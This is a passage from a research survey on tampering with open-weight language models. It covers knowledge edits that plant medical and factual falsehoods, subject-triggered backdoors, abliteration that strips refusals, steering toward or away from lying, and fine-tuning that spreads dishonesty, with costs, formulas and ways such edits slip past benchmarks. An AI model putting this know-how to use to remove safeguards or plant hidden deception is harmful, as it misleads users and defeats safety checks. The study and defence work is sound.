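To test whether the edits would go unnoticed, Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after editing on four benchmarks, averaging over five edits. ROME edits that planted misinformation lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 62.4% to 61.1%. The other three scores, for factual questions, school mathematics and inference between sentences, each changed by less than one point. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered the BoolQ score slightly more, to 59.9%. These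 scores were not enough to tell hostile edits from helpful ones, or either from no edit. Chen and colleagues did not examine the weights or activations.

Another of their experiments suggests that edits can have wider effects than those scores imply. They planted single stereotyped sentences, such as one that labels the poor performer in a mathematics class as female, and then gave the model a standard test of social bias. After they planted one sentence about gender, Llama 3 8B gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. A suitable test could therefore detect some single edits without any question about the planted sentence.

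### Medical misinformation

The same technique could do more harm in medicine, where a wrong dose or drug can injure a patient. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted 1,025 false biomedical statements in four models of under 10 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2. On average, the edits made the correct completion less probable and the false one much more probable, for both the original prompts and paraphrases. The models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text, did not change. The falsehoods also persisted when the researchers asked unrelated questions before returning to the subject.

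They describe the attack as changing 1.1% of the weights, but that figure seems to be the size of the whole edited matrix rather than the size of the rank-one change.

Han and colleagues also wrote false statements to match questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. After they edited Llama 3 8B with these statements, it changed its answer to 36.0% of the questions. That rate is worrying for a medical assistant, but a changed answer may not be the one the attacker wanted.

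They argue that the models absorbed the false statements and could reason with them. In one example, an edited GPT-J presented nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Their main evidence is that text generated after the edits was more similar to the planted statements, as measured by a separate language model trained on biomedical text. This shows that the falsehood affects related text, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that merely repeated the planted words would also score as more similar.

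### Facts that should follow

A better test of reasoning is to ask about facts that the planted one implies. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for this, gives the example of a model edited to name Rishi Sunak as the British Prime Minister instead of Boris Johnson. If the model has incorporated the edit, it should also change its answer to the question of who is married to the British Prime Minister. Answering takes two steps, identifying the Prime Minister and then identifying that person's spouse, and only the first involves the edited fact.

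Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, assembled 5,000 edits with questions of this sort. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should also still name Prince's real sister and give the same answer as before about his mother. In tests of three editing methods on five models, the models learned the edited facts but often failed to apply their consequences. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors.

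Newer methods still miss many consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes its own editing method, also reports results for AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects from Cohen and colleagues' set. AlphaEdit applied the new fact to other names for the subject every time. It got 21% of the simple logical consequences right, and 48% of the questions that asked for a further fact about the new answer. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and SUIT's own method all got no answers right when the question identified the edited subject by its relation to something else, as with the founder of the record company. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) also reports that performance falls as questions require more steps.

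Researchers were still working on this problem in June 2026. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports relative gains over the best earlier method of 6.3% on two-step questions and 15.8% on four-step questions, using Llama 3 8B. Its editor treats the other changed facts in each chain of reasoning as part of the same edit, so the gain does not mean that a model works out the consequences of one planted fact by itself.

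Slocum and colleagues also used AlphaEdit for the surgical edits that did poorly in their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. To give the method a fair chance, they split a detailed description of each of 24 false facts into one-sentence edits. The edits often planted one aspect or consequence of the falsehood without producing a coherent belief. A planted date or dosage can still mislead someone who asks for it directly, but these methods don't reliably give a model a consistent false account of a subject.

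### Side effects

The benchmark results above suggest that one edit usually does little visible damage. The damage is worst for facts close to the target. In the *SUIT* results, only 60% of the tested answers about other properties of the edited subject were correct after editing with AlphaEdit.

Repeated edits do far more harm. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact after another and found that accuracy on facts about neighbouring subjects fell steadily. Earlier edits were also lost, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to plant 10,000 facts in the same model. With ROME, applied one edit at a time, only 21.0% of the edits succeeded, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, 96.7% succeeded, and accuracy on unrelated facts was almost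 unchanged at 26.6%.

AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave other knowledge untouched, has the strongest theory, but its protection is imperfect in practice. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the planted facts had taken hold and the model's text was nearly as fluent as before. But the model's score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with a fall to 49.4% under ROME. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which Fang and colleagues drew from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Even for those keys it is approximate, because the method treats directions that the keys use very little as unused.

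An attacker who wants a model to mislead people on a few subjects does not need thousands of edits. Defenders therefore gain little from the fact that heavily edited models collapse. The damage that a single edit does to closely related facts matters more to them.

### Why a planted falsehood is not yet a lie

The PoisonGPT model does not count as lying under Ren and colleagues' test when it names Gagarin, because the edit also changes its answers to the neutral questions that measure belief. Its answer is false and may harm the user, but it does not contradict any settled belief that the test can detect.

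One could object that the edited model still contains the true answer. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing a model's answer about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark, and altering both requires two edits. So the PoisonGPT model might still describe Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon when asked about him by name. Its false answer would then conflict with information it still stores, which looks more like lying.

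But this conflict need not involve concealment. Even unedited language models store a fact and its reverse separately, and a person can hold two incompatible beliefs without noticing. The model would be lying in a fuller sense only if the truth were available to it while it gave the false answer. ROME's design suggests the truth isn't available, because the edit changes what the lookup returns before later layers form a reply. Failures on implied questions can't show whether the model is hiding the truth, because a model that hasn't drawn a conclusion can give the same answers as one that hides it.

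Slocum and colleagues came closer by telling edited models that their training had included something false and asking them what they really believed. The falsehoods planted with AlphaEdit did not hold up under this pressure. The old belief may have survived underneath, or the edits may simply never have worked well, since they also did poorly without pressure.

A targeted lie needs an edit that changes what the model says under some condition without changing what it believes. The closest result is *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025), which used model editing to install backdoors triggered by a whole subject, such as computer science or ancient civilisations, rather than a particular word. It covers eight subjects in three models. The backdoors worked at high rates with almost no change in benchmark scores, and each edit took about 15 to 22 seconds.

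The work by Grimes and colleagues is better evidence for selective deception than PoisonGPT in one respect, because it ties a behaviour to a broad subject rather than a single stored fact. However, the behaviours they planted were refusing requests and answering harmful questions that the model would normally refuse, and neither requires the model to assert something false. Both concern the model's output, which an edit can change without changing its stored knowledge, and lying depends on the same separation between output and knowledge.

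## What the removal of refusals shows

Abliteration is the best-documented case of a small edit that removes a trained disposition. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an abliterated model answers those requests using knowledge it already had. Researchers have measured the resources the edit takes, how many people publish abliterated models, what else the edit changes and which models it works less well on. Nobody has comparable evidence about edits to honesty, so abliteration is the natural precedent, though an imperfect one.

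### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every token position after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate, and they used a separate set of instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model least in other respects.

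Removing this one direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model replied that the information could be dangerous. They do not claim to know what the direction means. It may represent harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence.

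To make the removal permanent, they applied the weight edit described earlier to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the edit is

W′ = W − rrᵀW.

In two dimensions, let r = (1, 0) and let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then rrᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so rrᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting rrᵀW from W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 1), W returns (3, 3) and W′ returns (0, 3), so the subtraction removes the part of the output along r and leaves the rest unchanged.

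The change to W in this example is the column (−1, 0) times the row (2, 1), so it has rank one. The edit makes a rank-one change to every matrix it touches. The row, rᵀW, differs from matrix to matrix, but the column is always −r. Abliteration is therefore many rank-one changes (65 in the Llama model described earlier) that all act along one direction. Unlike ROME's row, which singles out one subject, the row here measures how much the matrix would have written along r for any input, so the edit affects every prompt on which the model would have used that direction.

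Arditi and colleagues estimate that the edit costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. It requires neither further training nor examples of harmful answers. The edited Qwen models complied with 78–84% of 159 harmful requests, up from 7–10% before the edit. The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 22.6% of the requests when given the default prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and with 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompt fully explains this gap.

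*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, which complicates the idea of a single direction. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model couldn't do. But steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. One direction may therefore be enough to control most refusals, even if the model represents them in several ways.

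### How many people do it

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safety training. The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. These are a small share of the site's more than 2 million models, and one popular Qwen model alone had 38.4 million downloads. The count covers fine-tuned and merged models as well as abliterated ones. Because the search terms included "roleplay", it probably also includes some models that nobody altered to weaken their safety training.

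Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Because the two groups are small and contain different models, this comparison does not measure the effect of editing on any one model. One of the unmodified models, a DeepSeek distillation, complied with 39% of the prompts. Still, the choice of models cannot easily explain such a wide gap, and the result is consistent with other tests. In a pilot benchmark of terrorism-related requests, which Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes in CTC Sentinel (2026), two modified community models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

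The practice has grown since. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories up to March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Producers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a tool reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards. Most copies come from people other than the original producer, and three accounts made 52% of them. Deleting an original from a registry therefore leaves many copies in circulation, and the same would presumably be true of a model with a hidden edit.

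Both counts relied on publishers to disclose their changes, so they do not measure how many models were changed without disclosure. The labels are also imprecise. Messenger, whose scanner looks for altered safety training in a model's activations, found that two models labelled "abliterated" had been modified in mechanically different ways.

### What else the edit changes

People who publish abliterated models often present them as the original models without the refusals. The first benchmark results mostly supported this. Arditi and colleagues found that scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics barely changed in most models. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a common falsehood. For example, it fell from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama 3 70B and from 55.4% to 51.9% in Yi 34B.

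Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test's questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to the kinds of questions that models refuse. That is plausible, but it also means that an edit aimed at refusal made models slightly less truthful. A benchmark score cannot show whether the edit also made them less honest, because a model that repeats a myth may have lost the correct belief or may still hold it and contradict it.

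Other results depend heavily on the method and the model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four implementations of abliteration on 16 models of roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, though not every implementation ran on every model. The change in score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, ranged from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81. Two of the methods changed the score by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

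People who remove refusals from models commonly measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and edited models. If P(i) is the original model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the edited model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Young measured it on the first token of each reply to 100 harmless prompts and treated values below 0.1 as excellent preservation. One method, applied to eight models, gave values from 0.043 to 1.646.

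A model's answers can change even when the divergence score is low. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and an edit swaps the two. The opposite answer is now more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08. The usual measurement also covers only the first token, and harmless prompts may not touch the subjects on which the model has changed.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found this weakness in practice. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03), while divergence computed over whole replies correlated more strongly (−0.48). One edited version of Gemma 4 31B met the limit of 0.1 but lost 53 percentage points on a coding test and an average of 21.4 points across five benchmarks. A defender who screened downloads by first-token divergence would have accepted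 that model, even though an ordinary coding test would have exposed the damage.

Some side effects are harder to notice because they change a model's judgement but not its competence. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B on 21,600 decisions about Polish shares. Each model played a fund's research director. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate transcript, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the coming week. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

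The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both versions of each model saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market cannot explain it. General damage from the edit is also unlikely to explain it, because every reply was in the required format and Qwen followed its instructions as well as before. No version showed any skill at prediction.

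Fafuła also required each model to write one sentence arguing against its own decision. After the edit, words of uncertainty in these sentences fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen, while words such as "although" became more common. This resembles suppressing doubt, which is one kind of tampering with honesty. But the models' numerical confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, so it would be too strong to say that the edit made both models overconfident.

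The increase in optimism is the firmest of these results because Fafuła had registered that prediction in advance, whereas the list of uncertainty words dates from after the run. All the decisions came from one task in one language, and both abliterated models came from the same publisher, which has not fully disclosed its procedure. The effect could also be a general positivity unrelated to finance.

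During the study, the abliterated Gemma's repository contained an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the run with the original template. Anyone who downloads an altered model and checks only its weights would miss such a difference, even though it changes the model's input.

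### Whether newer models and defences resist

If safety training had become harder to remove, newer models would refuse more often than older ones after the same edit. Young's 2026 study tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. The third column gives results for a method that removes one refusal direction, generally the most effective of the direction-based variants tested. The fourth gives results for a method that fits a rank-50 change to each matrix without assuming such a direction exists.

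| Older → newer model | Unedited | One direction removed | Rank-50 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77 → 90 | 4 → 14 | 6 → 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88 → 89 | 45 → 40 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83 → 84 | 4 → 65 | 13 → 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56 → 74 | 7 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72 → 89 | 14 → 18 | 5 → 19 |

Newer models are not generally more resistant. Resistance increased most clearly in OLMo, but only against methods that remove directions; the rank-50 change worked about as well on the new OLMo as on the old one. In Qwen, the newer 27-billion-parameter model kept more refusals under both methods in the table. Many of the other differences are hard to interpret because the results vary from run to run. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed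 by about 9 percentage points, and once by 25.

How many refusals remain also depends on how hard the editor tries. Each of Young's edits came from a search of 100 trials under the limit on divergence. Publicly available versions of two of the newer models refused much less often than Young's. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B only 0.7%, with average capability within a percentage point of the original. A model that resists one edit on a fixed budget may therefore offer little resistance to an editor who tries harder.

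The evidence is more limited for the largest open models. Hadley reports a demonstration of refusal removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but describes the process at that scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, on July 27, 2026. Hadley wrote that month that nobody outside the company could say what would remain of Kimi K3's safeguards after an attempt to remove them.

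Developers can also train models to resist abliteration. In one defence that Young reviews, training against the removal of the refusal direction cut the attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. In another, training on longer refusals limited the fall in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in undefended models. Defences designed against harmful fine-tuning did much worse against abliteration. With these defences, an attacker allowed 96 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% without them.

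In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences, including one trained against simulated removal of its refusals. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a knowledge test by at most 10%. For every model, defended or not, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A publisher of open weights cannot choose which attack people will use, so a defence that stops only abliteration does not protect the model's refusals for long.

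Young's review includes an unusual defence that makes a model give falsified answers to most hazardous requests once someone has removed its refusals. The developer builds it in for protection, rather than a later editor adding it, but it is still an example of false answers confined to chosen subjects and a chosen condition. Simple abliteration does not confine false answers in this way.

### How far the precedent reaches

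Abliteration shows that a disposition can be easy to remove even if it took considerable training to create, so we can't assume that honesty is protected because developers trained for it. But refusal may be an unusually easy target. Harmful and harmless requests provide an obvious contrast for computing a direction, and the editor only has to remove a behavior. The model already has the knowledge to answer, and almost any useful answer counts as success.

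A targeted lie requires a more selective edit than the removal of refusals. The edit must act on one subject or for certain users, produce a particular falsehood and leave other answers unchanged. The formula for abliteration contains nothing that selects a subject, and abliteration also changed decisions about shares, which have no obvious connection to harmful requests. Even if a model has a direction for honesty that an editor could remove in the same way, removing it everywhere would not produce a lie confined to one subject.

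A deceptive edit also differs from the removal of refusals because it has to work on a user who does not know about it and may have no reason to test for it. People who download an uncensored model usually want the change, and a few harmful requests are enough to reveal it. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B and asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, the model wrote one, but the person who requested it knew the article was false.

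The shift that Fafuła measured is closer to this situation. Someone who asked an abliterated model for investment advice would get more optimistic answers than the original model gives, but no single answer would reveal the difference, which took thousands of paired decisions to measure. This makes it reasonable to worry about hard-to-notice changes in what models tell people. However, nobody chose the subject or direction of this shift, and an attacker would need to control both.

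## Whether honesty can be edited as easily as refusal

Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by editing out a single direction. Honesty would be as easy to edit if an equally simple change made a model contradict its own beliefs in ordinary conversation, with no instruction to lie, and left its other abilities mostly intact. Several groups have found directions that make models lie more or less often, or that change which statements a model labels as true. But most of these groups edited activations rather than weights, and many of their tests began with a prompt that told the model to lie.

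### Steering towards and away from lies

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, computed a lying direction for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 pairs of prompts designed to draw out true and untrue statements. They took the difference in activations within each pair and used principal component analysis to find the main direction the differences share. Then they added multiples of this direction at layers 10 to 15. The unsteered model still answered honestly 20% of the time when a prompt told it to lie. Steering towards honesty raised this to 60%, and steering towards lying lowered it to 0%.

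Before steering cut honesty to 0%, the prompt had already made the model dishonest in four cases out of five. The result therefore shows that the direction affects how thoroughly the model carries out an order to lie, but not that the same vector would make it lie to someone who simply asked a question. Steering towards lying also did more damage than steering towards honesty. At half strength, it cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 61.3% to 57.1%, while full-strength steering towards honesty cut it to 59.7%.

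Huan and colleagues also tested a sales agent that had a motive to lie but was not directly told to. Over three rounds of conversation with a simulated buyer, steering the agent towards honesty gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales than changing its prompt. Steering towards dishonesty was mostly no better than prompting, but it did raise sales further among agents that were already very dishonest.

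Another of their experiments suggests a reason for this asymmetry. The model's attention blocks divide their work among 1,024 heads. When Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of them and told the model to lie, it gave wrong answers no more often than it did through ordinary error. An editor could make this change permanent by zeroing the columns of the attention output matrices that read from those heads, but that would only make the model more honest. The model seems to prepare a lie at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, and they did not find the same pattern when it told the truth. If lying takes extra computation on top of a truthful default, there may be no component whose removal makes a model lie, whereas there was one whose removal stopped refusals.

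Steering for honesty also works when the pressure to lie is less direct. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering over many layers, with strengths that follow a bell curve. This improved honesty on the MASK benchmark in six of seven models, compared with both no steering and single-layer steering.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which nobody tells the model to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Deception here includes staying silent while others walk into danger, as well as lying. With Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent, an honesty steering vector cut the share of deceptive games to 0%. A rank-64 LoRA adapter, trained to favour honest answers over dishonest ones, cut it to 6% (three of 49 games).

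The adapter is the best evidence so far that a low-rank weight change can shift a model's honesty in general. However, Casey and colleagues compared only interventions meant to make the model more honest, and an adapter trained to make it less honest might not generalise as well.

### Truth has more than one direction

Some researchers have looked for a direction for truth rather than for lying. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark computed one from the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, reproduced part of that study with their own software. They computed the direction from statements about cities in Llama 2 13B and applied it to statements about Spanish–English translation, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. Adding the direction to the activations on false statements closed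 88% of the gap between the model's treatment of true and false statements, and subtracting it from the activations on true ones closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85% and 97%.

This simple edit had large effects, which have since been reproduced. But the effects concern what the model judges to be true, so they are more relevant to changing a model's beliefs than to making it contradict them. The edit also acted only at two token positions around the full stop of a short statement, whereas a vector stored as a bias would act on every token.

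Models seem to have many truthfulness directions, which makes tampering harder for an attacker than if one direction governed all truthfulness. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some directions separate true from false in almost every kind of statement, while others work only for one kind, such as logic or fiction. To isolate the general directions, they trained a probe on all kinds of statement together, projected its direction out of the activations and repeated the process several times. They then trained probes on one kind of statement at a time, using what remained of the activations.

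Ying and colleagues next tested whether these directions influence answers, using 1,024 factual questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each question they measured log P(correct) − log P(wrong), where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, improving the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, worsening the odds by about 7%. They describe the effects as modest changes in confidence that do not reliably change the model's answer, and suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. They also note that factual questions may have favoured directions learned from factual statements.

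The small size of these effects is informative because the edit could be stored in a model file. Ying and colleagues added each direction to the output bias of one feed-forward block, which is effectively a weight edit. They used one layer and one strength, so a stronger edit might do more. Specific directions are specific to a type of truth, such as ethics or definitions, rather than a subject such as vaccines, so they may not suit targeted lies.

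The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified negated statements, labelling true sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Someone editing the model with a direction from those layers would have confused truth with the absence of the word "not". For arithmetic, a truth direction emerged only in much later layers.

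Removing a direction that can be used to read truth may have little effect on a model's replies. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model, 25 facts with five phrasings of a falsehood about each. They found 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although the right answer was still readable in its later layers. Removing the direction for the false answer's token restored the right answer in 11 of these cases. Removing the direction a probe had learned to tell false premises from true ones restored it in none and changed only three replies.

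This comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage. The probe was most accurate at layer 10 (77%), but Davide and Collovà removed its direction at layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was about 61%. Also, 18 of the 25 cases came from a single phrasing, in which the question presupposed the falsehood. The successful edit doesn't let an attacker control honesty in general either. It needs a different direction for each wrong answer, so it is more like editing a fact.

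Directions found by training models on wrong answers have a similar problem. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and found a direction that separated honest from dishonest responses but did not transfer reliably to reworded questions. LoRA training also left its own trace in the activations, so it is hard to attribute the separation to dishonesty alone. It remains unresolved whether the direction affects the models' answers.

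### Suppressing doubt

The evidence that a few components control a behavior is stronger for expressing doubt. Mazzaccara and colleagues removed words like "might" from Qwen3-4B's answers by suppressing 20 features, while suppressing random features had no such effect. The 20 features also influence other ways of expressing doubt. Amplifying them threefold turned 30 of 82 answers to which the model had wrongly committed itself into "I don't know".

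The features had almost no influence on numerical confidence. When asked to rate its certainty from 1 to 5, the unedited model gave the top score in 80% of the puzzles that called for a lower one. Amplifying the features corrected only one of 241 such errors. An attacker would therefore find little doubt to remove from this model's scores, which would already mislead a user who relied on them.

Doubt is more like refusal than truthfulness is, because an attacker would only have to remove a small mechanism. But removing it from the weights could be harder than removing it while the model runs. The features come from transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of feed-forward blocks, and each feature is active only on some inputs. Projecting the features' directions out of the weights would affect everything the model writes along those directions, including information unrelated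 to doubt.

### A weight edit against orders to lie

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited weights directly to make models less willing to lie on command. They wrote pairs of prompts that request false or truthful answers to the same questions, then measured how active each input of each weight matrix was under the two requests. Let F be an input's average activity when the prompt requests falsehood, and T its average activity when the prompt requests truth. The contrast for that input is

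c = vF − (1 − v)T, with v = r/(1 + r) and r = 0.37.

This makes v about 0.27, and c is positive only when F is more than about 2.7 times T. For example, an input with F = 10 and T = 2 has a contrast of about 1.24, but one with F = 10 and T = 5 has a contrast of about −0.95. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the contrast of its input. In each attention and feed-forward matrix, the method then multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights by 1 + α, where α is negative. An α of −0.5 halves these weights, −1 sets them to zero, and −1.25 reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their original size.

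The table shows the average percentage of honest answers from five models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters when prompted to lie. An answer counts as honest if it matches the one the unedited model gives when asked plainly.

| Method | LIARS' BENCH | AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Prompt that asks for honesty | 77.4 | 53.8 |
| Activation steering at one layer | 78.7 | 74.8 |
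| Weight edit | 84.9 | 79.4 |

The edit is sparse rather than low-rank. In the Llama feed-forward matrix described earlier, 4% is about 2.3 million entries, and the method does not limit the rank of the change.

The edit also seems to affect obedience more than honesty. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that it does not reduce lying driven by incentives. On four models, it reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 percentage points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. In Llama, a similar edit against sexist instructions, built without any prompts about lying, also made the model more honest when ordered to lie. The researchers conclude that part of what they remove is a shared mechanism for following such orders.

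The researchers also tried to increase lying by multiplying the selected weights in Llama 3.1 8B by four instead of shrinking them. Lying rose by about 12 percentage points, but accuracy on neutral questions fell by seven points and perplexity rose by about 20%. They point out that asking the model to lie works better, and do not consider the method a useful way to induce deception. These results are reassuring about this particular edit, mainly because its effect was weak and it damaged the model. The comparison with asking is less relevant to tampering, because an attacker who distributes a model file may not control the user's prompt.

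### Fine-tuning that spreads dishonesty

An attacker could also try to train dishonesty into a model indirectly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this misbehavior includes dishonesty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and compared the resulting models with ones fine-tuned on sound versions of the same material.

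One part of MASK tests whether a model will state known facts under pressure. The honesty score on this part was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 after wrong advice and 55.1 after correct advice. When Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data, scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not systematically decline, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

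Other results are less consistent. Training on wrong mathematics had the opposite effect on MASK's disinformation questions. On DeceptionBench, which also compares what models say with what they believe, the unmodified model's deception rate was 26.9%. Training on subtly insecure code raised it to 31.6%, but training on severely insecure code left it almost unchanged at 26.8%.

The results for mixed training data are also uneven. Hu and colleagues report that Llama becomes clearly more deceptive on DeceptionBench when about 30% of the training data is bad, while Qwen2.5 7B does so at only 2%. But Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 30.6% with 30%, and only 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad data. Judging from the published percentages, the test appears to have about 180 scenarios, so that rise is only seven more deceptive answers. Qwen's rate kept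 rising as the share of bad data increased, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but neither threshold is precise.

### Rank-one adapters

Much smaller weight changes can produce the same side effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on insecure code and then asked the models eight unrelated questions. In Qwen2.5-32B, 10.4% of answers were coherent and misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In separate runs that updated all the weights, the figure was 0.3%.

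The smallest change had the broadest effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training amplifies the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill instead. If they are right, a defender should not assume that a lower-rank edit has milder effects.

The evidence for that pattern is still thin. The comparison used one training run per rank, and in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports emergent misalignment in the 14-billion-parameter model, with both a single rank-one adapter and rank-32 adapters. The difference may be due to the training data, because that study used risky financial advice, which is more openly harmful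 than insecure code.

Rao and colleagues also show that such results can depend heavily on superficial features of the data. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

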